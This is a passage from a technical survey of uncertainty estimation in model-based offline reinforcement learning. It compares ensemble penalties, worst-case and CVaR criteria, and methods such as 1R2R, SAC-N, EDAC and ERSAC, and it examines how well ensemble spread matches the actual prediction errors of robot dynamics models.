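Only the autoregressive model produced agents that could make the hopper do more than stand up, which earns a score of about 30. On held-out data, the ensemble overestimated its own error. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's predicted variance was already about right, and that adding the disagreement between members made the total too large.

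This is a good argument against assuming that an ensemble is necessary, but weak evidence that autoregressive models are better. The experiment covers one robot, and the ensemble may have been poor, since MOPO had scored 67.5 on an earlier version of the medium-replay data. The autoregressive model was also usually worse at predicting ten steps ahead. Predicted variances are unreliable outside the data, where an offline agent most needs them, as they were in PETS.

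Ensembles are also impractical for some newer models. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes an offline method built on diffusion models, which generate a trajectory by gradually removing noise. These models output no variance, and training several of them takes too much computation, so the method uses a different uncertainty measure, similar to MOReL's.

### The penalty in current methods

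Subtracting a weighted uncertainty penalty from the reward remains common. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied this method to the ANYmal-D robot, measuring uncertainty as the variance among the means of five prediction heads. With a weight of 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model but stumbled or failed to walk when tested outside it. With a weight of 2 or more, the robot often stood still. A weight of 1 worked, though they warn that other tasks may need a different weight. They also trained a walking policy on about an hour of data from the real robot.

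*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest pairwise difference for games with several players. *IPD* (2026) compares the members' whole predicted distributions in pairs, so differences in predicted noise also count. *UNIQ* addresses the problem of scale by normalising the spread with conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data. It then subtracts the result from value estimates instead of rewards.

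Other methods estimate uncertainty but do not subtract it as a penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode at unreliable states, as MOReL does, but gives zero reward afterwards. This is pessimistic only where the agent could otherwise expect a positive return. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) trains less often on uncertain simulated data, because a penalty would increase the error where the model already underestimates the reward. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats return and uncertainty as separate objectives and trains a pool of policies that balance them differently. When the agents later went online, the most cautious policy did best on the original task and the least cautious did best on a changed one, so no single weight would have suited both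 tasks.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether to penalise disagreement at all. A Bayesian agent maximises its average return over the posterior, with no deduction for the posterior's spread. Suppose a dataset covers only one of two actions, and that action gives a reward half the time. A large enough penalty makes the agent choose the covered action forever, whereas a Bayesian agent tries the unknown action for a while after deployment and then keeps whichever is better.

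The NEUBAY method trains a policy with a memory on rollouts from an ensemble of 100 models. Each rollout uses one member throughout, following the posterior reading, and stops when disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset. The rollouts often last hundreds of steps. Stopping them much earlier ruined performance, because the agent then relied more on value estimates that were too high. The table shows average scores when a penalty is added to NEUBAY, with the penalty's weight scaled by the average disagreement in each dataset.

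| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit object handling | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Antmaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison favours the agent without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. The averages also combine very different results from individual datasets. On the medium hopper data, for example, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalised method in their comparison averaged 83.6 on D4RL locomotion, slightly better than NEUBAY. NEUBAY did best on poor datasets and on those with fairly varied behaviour, and was weaker where the data covered only a narrow range.

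## A finite ensemble as a set of scenarios

An agent can use an ensemble cautiously without subtracting a penalty from its rewards. It can treat the $N$ members as $N$ possible environments, estimate a policy's return in each, and judge the policy by those returns. The agent then has to choose how much weight to give the environments where the policy does badly. A small ensemble may not include the worst cases.

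### Mean, worst fraction and minimum

Let $J_i$ be a policy's expected return in member $i$, and number the members so that $J_1$ is the lowest return and $J_N$ the highest. Three common ways to turn the list into one score are

$$\text{mean} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} J_i, \qquad \text{minimum} = J_1 .$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the $N$ members, assuming $\alpha N$ is a whole number. It equals the mean when $\alpha = 1$ and the minimum when $\alpha = 1/N$.

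The table gives the returns of two policies in ten members, listed here from best to worst.

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | Worst fifth | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 60 | 30 | −50 | 70.6 | −10 | −50 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Policy A has the higher mean, but B is better by the other two criteria. B has the better CVaR for any $\alpha$ below about 0.84, so even mild risk aversion favors B.

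If the members are posterior draws, their mean estimates what a Bayesian agent maximises, but with only ten members the estimate is rough. The standard error of A's mean is 15, nearly three times A's lead over B. Without the last member, A's mean would be 84 and its minimum would be 30.

### What a short list leaves out

Suppose that worlds with a total posterior probability of 5 per cent are disastrous for some policy. Five independent draws miss all of them with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$, and then no criterion applied to those draws can detect the risk. It takes 59 draws for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one disastrous world. If the total probability of such worlds is 1 per cent, it takes 299.

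When a small ensemble includes a disaster, it overstates its probability. If the disaster has a posterior probability of 5 per cent, one disastrous member out of five gives it a weight of 20 per cent, four times too much. An ensemble of $N$ members cannot resolve a tail with probability below $1/N$, so with ten members the worst 5 per cent is the single worst member.

Another problem with the minimum is that it keeps falling as the ensemble grows. The table shows this for members whose returns are independent standard normal draws.

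| Members | Chance of missing a 5 per cent scenario | Expected minimum | Expected average of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| 10 | 60% | −1.54 | −1.27 |
| 20 | 36% | −1.87 | −1.33 |
| 50 | 8% | −2.25 | −1.37 |
| 100 | 0.6% | −2.51 | −1.39 |

Going from 5 to 100 members makes the minimum more than twice as pessimistic, even though the uncertainty about the world is the same. The average of the worst fifth (CVaR) instead settles at −1.40. Adding members therefore gives a better estimate of CVaR, but it also makes an agent that uses the minimum more averse to risk.

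All these figures assume independent draws. Networks trained on the same data are usually correlated, so they can miss a scenario more often than the table implies.

### One world per episode or a new one at each step

One can picture the minimum as the work of an adversary who chooses the world after seeing the policy. If the adversary has to choose one member for the whole episode, the policy's score is the lowest $J_i$. If it can choose again at every step, the value of a state becomes

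$$V(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\min_i \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M_i(s,a)}V(s')\Big],$$

where $M_i(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state in member $i$.

Suppose a route leads through ten doors and the robot gets one push at each. Each of the ensemble's ten members predicts that a different door opens only half the time and that the other nine always open. Every member gives the route a 50 per cent chance of success, so an adversary that must use one member for the whole route cannot lower it. An adversary that can switch members at each door always picks the one that predicts that door may stick. The chance of success then falls to $0.5^{10}$, about 1 in 1,000, which no member predicts.

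The second adversary could always stick with one member, so its worst case is at least as bad as the first one's. It can be far too pessimistic about long tasks if the posterior describes a single fixed world. But its worst case is easier to compute, because ordinary value learning can solve the equation above, which involves only the current and next states. If the adversary instead commits to one world, the agent's best action can depend on earlier events in the episode, because those events are evidence about which world the agent is in.

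CVaR also has a static version, which averages over the worst fraction of whole episodes, and a dynamic version, which averages over the worst fraction of outcomes at each step.

### EPOpt and the worst fraction of episodes

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) was an early deep-learning method based on the static version. It trained robot policies on an ensemble of simulators that differed in physical quantities such as torso mass, ground friction and joint damping. Each member was a setting of a known physics engine, drawn from a hand-chosen distribution, rather than a learned network.

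Each round of training draws 240 simulators and runs one episode in each. The algorithm then updates the policy on only the $\epsilon$ fraction of episodes with the lowest returns, which is 24 episodes when $\epsilon = 0.1$. Starting with a small $\epsilon$ made training unstable, so the first 100 rounds use every episode.

The stated objective is the average return in the worst *models*, but the algorithm selects the worst *episodes*. With one episode per model, an unlucky start can place a good model's episode among the worst, so some randomness within the episode is counted as model uncertainty.

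A hopper trained by a standard method on a single torso mass fell over when the mass differed even slightly. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one policy worked for all masses from 3 to 9. The table gives returns over a grid of physical settings.

| Fraction used, $\epsilon$ | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
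| 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |

Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the mean by 2 per cent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Lowering it further to 0.05 reduced both and barely raised the 5th percentile, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes.

EPOpt largely avoids the problem of having a short list of scenarios because it draws new simulators every round. The chance that 240 draws all miss a scenario with 5 per cent probability is about 5 in a million. An ensemble of trained networks cannot do this, since each new draw means training another network. But EPOpt can only draw simulators that its designer's distribution allows. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this limit by fixing the torso mass at 6 during training while varying the other quantities. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had varied too.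 They also used Bayes' rule to update the distribution with data from a target robot that was very different from the initial guess. The agent found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target, while the standard method would have needed more than 20,000.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to learned models. Its agent, CARL, builds on PETS, which scores a plan by the average reward of its particles. CARL first trains the ensemble in a variety of practice environments. In the new environment, it scores each plan by only the worst half of its particles. As it collects data there, the particles move closer together and the agent becomes less cautious without any change to its settings. In four tests, including a car wider than those it had practiced with and a cheetah with a different joint disabled,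 CARL earned more reward with fewer catastrophic failures than the methods it was compared with.

### 1R2R and the worst fraction of next states

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, used the dynamic version for offline learning. Their algorithm, 1R2R, generates short rollouts from an ensemble of five dynamics models, much as MBPO does. At each simulated step it takes the following actions:

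1. It draws ten candidate next states, each from a randomly chosen member.
2. It evaluates each candidate with the current value function.
3. It discards the best ones and continues from a random choice among the rest. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it keeps the worst five, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ it drops only the best one.

The policy then trains on these unlucky transitions without a reward penalty. A second version of 1R2R, which uses the Wang risk measure, keeps all ten candidates but makes the worse ones more likely.

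To see what this does, suppose that the members' predicted means are spread around $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and that each member predicts Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_A$. Here $\sigma_E$ is epistemic and $\sigma_A$ aleatoric. If the value function is a straight line with slope $K$ near $\mu_0$, the value of a next state drawn from a random member has variance

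$$K^2(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2),$$

and averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ gives

$$V(\mu_0) - c_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad c_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\frac12(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))^2},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The multiple $c_\alpha$ is 0.20 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.80 for $\alpha = 0.5$.

For the three box-pushing models, the noise variance was 0.010 and the disagreement variance 0.027. If each metre is worth 10, the standard deviation of the value is 1.9, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the expected value falls by 1.5. If the members agreed and only the noise remained, it would fall by 0.8. The slope $K$ improves on MOPO's penalty because disagreement that barely affects the value now incurs only a very small penalty.

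Rigter and colleagues used only values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9, but even at 0.9 the caution accumulates over the steps. Suppose every step adds an independent shock of standard deviation 1 to the next state's value, and the discount factor is 0.99. With $\alpha = 0.9$, which drops the best tenth of outcomes at every step, the discounted deductions add up to about 19 over a long episode. The shocks partly cancel, so their discounted sum has a standard deviation of only 7. This is about as cautious as judging a policy by the worst 0.8 per cent of its episodes. The algorithm is somewhat less cautious than this because half of each training batch consists of real transitions, which it does not reweight.

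### What 1R2R achieved

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, which are deterministic, 1R2R outperformed most of the other methods and did about as well as the best. Without the reweighting, training diverged on several datasets. This is good evidence that caution about the next state can replace an explicit penalty.

Two noisy tasks tested the agent's caution about randomness. In one, the agent must exchange currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the other, it doses two HIV drugs whose effects vary. The table gives the average return over the worst tenth of episodes and over all episodes. CODAC is a model-free method that learns the distribution of returns. RAMBO is an earlier method that uses pessimistic simulated transitions but is not averse to noise.

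| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, all | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with one model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

On the currency task, reweighting doubled the result in the worst tenth but reduced the average by a fifth. Replacing the ensemble with a single model made hardly any difference, so almost all the gain came from avoiding noise. The ensemble may have mattered more on the HIV task, but the results without it varied a lot between runs.

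The third test added random forces, like gusts of wind, to the hopper and the walker. In Rigter and colleagues' results for the worst tenth of episodes, the CVaR version scored highest on three of the four "medium-replay" datasets and on none of the other eight datasets. They nevertheless describe it as the best method on both the "medium" and "medium-replay" datasets. On the medium-expert data for the walker with strong gusts, it scored 10.8, while a simple method that imitates the data and ignores risk scored 60.2.

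Using 15 models instead of 5 did not help, and the result in the worst tenth was lower on five of six walker datasets. This is somewhat expected, since with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above the algorithm never focuses on the far tail, where extra members would help most.

### Noise and ignorance in one penalty

The formula for 1R2R depends only on the sum $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2$, so it penalizes variance from a gamble with known odds as much as equal variance from the agent's lack of knowledge. The argument for this is that a bad outcome is bad whatever caused it, which is reasonable for one robot making one trip.

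It is less convincing when many decisions rest on the same model. Suppose a company plans to send 1,000 robots across frozen ponds, and its model gives each a 10 per cent chance of falling through. If the ice breaks at random, independently for each robot, the company will lose about 100 robots, give or take 10. If instead there is a 10 per cent chance that the ice is too thin to hold any of them, it will probably lose none but may lose all 1,000. The prediction for a single crossing is the same in both cases, and so is the deduction in 1R2R. A test crossing would show what will happen to the other robots only in the second case.

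Luis and colleagues point out that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty become impossible to separate once the agent averages its models, because the averaged environment is random even if every candidate environment is deterministic. Their agent therefore estimates only the epistemic variance of the value and uses it for caution offline or exploration online. Rigter and colleagues accept that the two kinds of uncertainty may need separate weights, especially if the ensemble estimates one of them badly, and suggest risk measures with a separate setting for each.

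### The minimum over many Q-functions

Value ensembles can use the same criteria, with the members' Q-values in place of returns in simulated worlds. The best-known example is SAC-N, from *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021). SAC-N is Soft Actor-Critic with $N$ Q-functions instead of the usual two. All the Q-functions train on a shared target that uses their minimum, and the policy trains to maximise the minimum Q-value. Because the algorithm takes a new minimum for every state and action, it corresponds to the adversary that can change worlds at each step.

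If the Q-values are Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is approximately

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma ,$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. The multiple of $\sigma$ is 0.6 for two networks and 3.0 for 500. In a run with ten networks on the half-cheetah, the gap between the mean and the minimum was much larger for random actions than for actions like those in the dataset, as the method requires.

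With two networks, SAC-N fails on most D4RL locomotion datasets. On the hopper medium dataset, it scored 0.8 with two networks and 100.3 with 500, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. It averaged 84.5 over 18 datasets, against 73.7 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method at the time, which lowers the values of actions outside the data. SAC-N needed five or fewer networks on the replay datasets, which contain varied behaviour, but 200 to 500 on several hopper datasets.

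One reason for such large ensembles is that $N$ is the only setting that controls the pessimism. MSG, which subtracts four or eight standard deviations directly, did about as well on locomotion tasks with 4 networks as with 64. An agent that takes a minimum would need nearly 20,000 independent Gaussian members to subtract four standard deviations. So hundreds of networks may have served mainly to raise a coefficient that a designer could have set directly. The comparison is imperfect because MSG's members also have separate targets.

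### EDAC and diverse gradients

An and colleagues had a different explanation, namely that the networks were too alike near the data. At an action $a$ in the dataset, training makes all the Q-functions agree. A small step of length $k$ in direction $w$ changes member $j$'s value by about $k\,w^\top g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of $Q_j$ with respect to the action. The variance among members after that step is

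$$\operatorname{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\,w^\top\operatorname{Var}(g_j)\,w .$$

If the gradients are nearly parallel, the policy can move away from the data in at least one direction with almost no penalty. On the hopper task, performance was poor when the gradients were closely aligned.

The paper's second algorithm, EDAC, adds a loss term that lowers the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients $g_j$ at the actions in the dataset. For gradients of length 1, this raises the sum of the eigenvalues of $\operatorname{Var}(g_j)$, which equals $1 - \lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. Raising the smallest eigenvalue, the variance in the worst direction, would be ideal but takes too much computation.

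An ensemble can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. Suppose it has four members and there are two action dimensions. If two gradients are $(1,0)$ and two are $(-1,0)$, their average is zero and the variance summed over both dimensions is at its maximum, but the second dimension has no variance. Gradients of $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ would vary in both dimensions, yet EDAC's extra term gives the two sets the same score.

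EDAC worked well in practice, averaging 85.2 on the 18 datasets and needing fewer than 50 networks on the hopper. The table compares the resources needed to train on the hopper's medium dataset.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 updates | GPU memory, GB |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic, 2 networks | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N, 500 networks | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC | 30.8 | 1.8 |

The 500 networks only doubled the time, because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. The largest gain was on a task where a robot hand turns a pen, with 5,000 recorded transitions from human demonstrations. On this task, SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC scored 52.1.

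EDAC, however, moves further from the posterior. Its extra term pushes the members' slopes apart at every action in the dataset, even where plenty of nearby data already determine the slope. The spread then depends partly on the weight the designer chooses for that term.

### From a list of members to an uncertainty set

SAC-N takes the minimum over ensemble members separately for each action, so it can produce a set of action values that matches no single member. Suppose one member assigns two actions values of 10 and 0, and the other assigns them 0 and 10. A policy that picks each action with equal probability is worth 5 under both members, but SAC-N gives it a value of 0 because it uses the lower value for each action.

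Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by treating a state's Q-values as one vector, with an entry for each action. Their method, ERSAC, builds a set of plausible vectors around the members' vectors and evaluates the policy at the worst point in the set. They compare three shapes:

- A box stretches from the lowest to the highest value of each action. They prove that this reproduces SAC-N.
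- A convex hull contains all weighted averages of the members. Its worst point for a given policy is always a member, so in the example the policy is worth 5.
- An ellipsoid is centred on the members' mean $\mu$ and shaped by their covariance $\Sigma$. It is just large enough to contain a chosen share of the members, usually 90 per cent.

For a policy with action probabilities $\pi$, the worst value in the ellipsoid is

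$$\pi^\top\mu - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi},$$

where $\Upsilon$ is the radius. This is again a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation, but the standard deviation is that of the policy's value as a whole. In the example it is zero, because one action is worth more exactly when the other is worth less.

An ellipsoid can extend beyond all the members, so it can represent worse cases than any of them, but only by assuming a shape for the tail that we cannot confirm from the members. Its pessimism also depends on the number of actions. For Gaussian values, covering 90 per cent takes a radius of 2.1 with two actions, 2.8 with four and 5.1 with the 18 actions of a full Atari controller.

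Instead of an ensemble, ERSAC can use an "epinet", which adds a small extra output to a single network. This output depends on a random input, so each random draw gives a different Q-function. The epinet includes a fixed prior function, and its training adds noise to the targets, as in the perturb-and-fit method. If the output is linear in the random input, the agent can compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ directly.

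Chenreddy and Delage tested ERSAC on problems with a few discrete actions, using datasets from policies with different attitudes to risk. The table gives returns averaged over those datasets, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a good reference policy scores 100.

| Task and dataset | SAC-N (box) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid, 90% | Ellipsoid from epinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement, 10 transitions per state | 84 | 86 | 90 | not tested |
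| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | not tested |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 | 106 |

The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce, as one would expect of epistemic uncertainty. On the small LunarLander dataset, replacing the box with the convex hull gained only 5 points, while replacing the hull with the ellipsoid gained another 23. Both the hull and the ellipsoid judge actions jointly, so joint judgement explains little of the improvement. A more likely reason is that the ellipsoid's mean and covariance use every member, whereas a minimum depends only on the lowest one. In the small RiverSwim test, shrinking the ellipsoid to cover 90 per cent of members instead of all of them raised the score from 55 to 60, which also suggests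 that extreme members do harm. The published comparisons do not include EDAC, so it is unclear how much of the gain more diverse members could have achieved.

The epinet version took 0.10 seconds per training epoch on LunarLander, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N. It also beat SAC-N in all five Atari games tested. It had the best score overall in two of those games, but its lead over CQL and implicit Q-learning in those two was only two points, less than the variation between runs.

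## How well spread tracks true error

An agent that ends its rollouts at uncertain states mainly needs the spread to be larger where the model's error is larger. An engineer estimating how likely a robot is to fall also needs the spread to match the size of the error. Planning over many steps also depends on whether errors at different states are correlated. In published tests, the spread of ensembles has usually ranked errors fairly well but has sometimes been far too small. Plain ensembles have also been no better than a single network at predicting several outcomes jointly.

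### Ranking and size

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of predictions by spread matches their order by actual error. It is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Multiplying every spread by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. Even an exact posterior would rarely score 1, because chance affects the size of each error.

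Coverage tests whether the spread is the right size. It is the fraction of true outcomes that fall within a chosen number of standard deviations of the prediction. If the errors are Gaussian and the spread is correct, about 68 per cent of outcomes fall within one standard deviation and 95 per cent within two. The error-to-spread ratio, which is the average absolute error divided by the average spread, also tests size. For Gaussian errors it should be $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ rather than 1, because the average distance of a Gaussian from its mean is smaller than its standard deviation.

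Suppose two ensembles predict where a box will stop after each of six pushes. The table gives the errors and spreads in centimetres.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Rank correlation | Coverage | Error-to-spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | | | |
| Spread of ensemble A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0% | 10 |
| Spread of ensemble B | 5.5 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 4 | 5 | −0.03 | 67% | 0.80 |

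Ensemble A's spread ranks the six errors perfectly, but every error is larger than one standard deviation. Ensemble B has the right coverage and the right ratio, but its spread doesn't help predict which pushes will have the largest errors. Multiplying A's spreads by 10 would correct their size, but rescaling B's spreads would not correct their ranking.

The 68 per cent standard is a little too strict for small ensembles, because a few draws give only rough estimates of the mean and the standard deviation. With five independent draws from an exact Gaussian posterior, one standard deviation around their average contains the truth only 54 to 59 per cent of the time. With three draws the figure is 45 to 52 per cent. (The lower numbers apply if the formula for the variance divides by $N$, and the higher ones if it divides by $N-1$.)

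### Six penalties checked against a simulator

Lu and colleagues compared six penalties with the dynamics models' actual errors on MuJoCo's half-cheetah and hopper. Four are the largest predicted noise, the largest pairwise difference, the ensemble standard deviation and its square, the ensemble variance. The other two compare the probabilities that the members predict. One is the variance of the log-likelihoods that all members assign to a next state drawn from a single member. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far one random member's predicted distribution is from that of the remaining members.

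Lu and colleagues first trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. To test the penalties under model exploitation, they also trained policies inside the models without any penalty. They kept the five policies whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns, recorded the simulated states these policies reached, and loaded each state and action into MuJoCo to get the correct next state. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error.

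| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | Half-cheetah, exploited states | Hopper, exploited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
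| KL divergence from other members | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best or tied for best in every comparison, but on the half-cheetah task its correlation with true error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 in the states where a warning matters most. The two likelihood-based penalties were nearly useless in most cases.

The largest noise predicted by any ensemble member ranked errors almost as well as the measures that include disagreement. MuJoCo has no noise, so the predicted noise must reflect the networks' own errors, as it seemed to in PETS. A penalty can therefore rank errors well while ignoring disagreement, so good ranking is weak evidence that the members resemble posterior draws.

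Within a single rollout, errors tended to come in brief spikes, after which the model's predictions could become accurate again. Lu and colleagues tested whether the penalties could be used to detect these spikes. A step from the worst tenth by error had a higher ensemble standard deviation than a step from the rest 90 per cent of the time. For the worst hundredth, this rose to 93 per cent, but such steps are so rare that only about a quarter of the steps flagged by a high standard deviation were among them, averaged over thresholds. Ending rollouts at flagged steps would therefore stop many accurate ones.

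The same penalty was worse at identifying simulated states far from the nearest data point, at 79 per cent rather than 90. In one hopper rollout, the model made large errors at states close to the data and predicted well at some distant ones. The penalty's weaker link to distance is partly an advantage, because an agent can learn from accurate predictions outside its dataset. It also means that a small spread does not show that data are nearby.

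More recent evidence suggests that the ranking itself weakens with distance from the training data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied models that predict in a compressed internal representation of the state. Disagreement ranked their errors well only near the conditions the training data covered. Correcting the disagreement for how well the data supported each input made the ranking worse in both transfer tests, although the uncorrected disagreement remained informative there.

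### The RWM-U robot model

Li and colleagues built the model now called RWM-U for the ANYmal-D robot. It uses disagreement among five prediction heads as a reward penalty. They plotted this disagreement along a rollout and reported that it "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", but gave no correlation. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested this claim on the released model and on rebuilt versions. The data are ten 20-second episodes at 50 steps per second, which give 20 non-overlapping trajectories.

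Disagreement ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over rollouts of 100 steps, the length that Li and colleagues use to train policies. Part of this correlation could arise simply because errors and disagreement both tend to grow during a rollout, so even a step counter would rank errors to some extent. Singh found that disagreement ranked them better than a step counter at every tested rollout length of eight steps or more. On 70 shorter segments, disagreement also beat another readily available signal, the size of the movement that the model predicts. Over whole trajectories, the planned test of that comparison was inconclusive.

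The spread was far too small. Only 16 per cent of errors were within one standard deviation at one step, and only 4.6 per cent were over 100 steps. Reaching 68 per cent would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps.

### Why the spread is too small

One cause is that the code Singh tested feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to all five members after each step of the rollout. As in the earlier drift example, the spread at step 100 therefore measures only how much the members disagree about that single step, while the error has been accumulating since the start.

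Singh also let each member continue from its own predictions. On the released model, this raised coverage over 100 steps from 4.6 to 33 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, it closed three quarters of the gap between spread and error, which would reduce an error-to-spread ratio of 30 to about 2.3. Singh did not test the released code's policy-training rollouts, which follow one member in each simulated environment. The 4.6 per cent figure therefore applies to the model's forecasts and may not apply to the data used to train its policies.

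Another cause is the network's design. The five heads share a recurrent trunk, a network that summarises the robot's recent history, and the ensemble members have 89 per cent of their parameters in common. If the trunk's summary leaves out a slipping foot, all five heads lack that information, so their disagreement cannot reveal the omission. Singh compared shared trunks with separately trained networks, letting each member follow its own predictions.

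| Ensemble | Trajectories | Squared error over squared spread, one step | Coverage over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, five heads | 20 | 174 | 33% |
| Rebuilt, five heads | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Five separate networks | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |
| Rebuilt, five heads, each episode held out once | 20 | not measured | 42% |
| Three separate networks, each episode held out once | 20 | not measured | 48% |

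On the 20 trajectories, using separate networks improved the error-to-spread ratio over 100 steps by a factor of 1.8. Separate networks have 3.5 times as many parameters, so the lack of sharing may not explain the whole improvement. A comparison at equal parameter counts included too little data to tell.

Singh judges the coverage against 68 per cent and concludes that even separate networks fall short. They do much better against the standard for small ensembles, because even perfect posterior draws would cover only 54 to 59 per cent with five members and 45 to 52 per cent with three. Their one-step result is less favourable, with a ratio of squared error to squared spread of 2.6, whereas five perfect draws would give at most 1.5. Singh suggests that part of the one-step error may come from the limits of the model, which the spread among members cannot measure.

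The heads also predict their own noise, and here the fault is in the loss function. PETS trains its networks with the Gaussian likelihood. RWM-U's code instead draws a sample $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ from the predicted Gaussian and minimises its squared distance from the observed value $y$. Averaged over the random number $\varepsilon$, this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2 ,$$

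which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$ however noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, heads that Singh trained this way predicted noise 22 times too small. With the Gaussian likelihood, which the code contains but does not use, the predicted level was almost exactly right. In the released model, the predicted noise is 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error.

Li and colleagues took the low predicted noise as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but the loss would drive the predicted noise towards zero in any environment. Their reward penalty uses only the disagreement between heads, so this fault does not affect it directly. The fault would affect the ensemble standard deviation, the best penalty in Lu and colleagues' comparison, because that measure includes the predicted noise.

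Singh's tests cover one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, and the records do not show which data the released model was trained on. Singh did not train any policies, so the tests do not measure how much reward an agent would lose because of the wrong scale.

### Rescaling the spread

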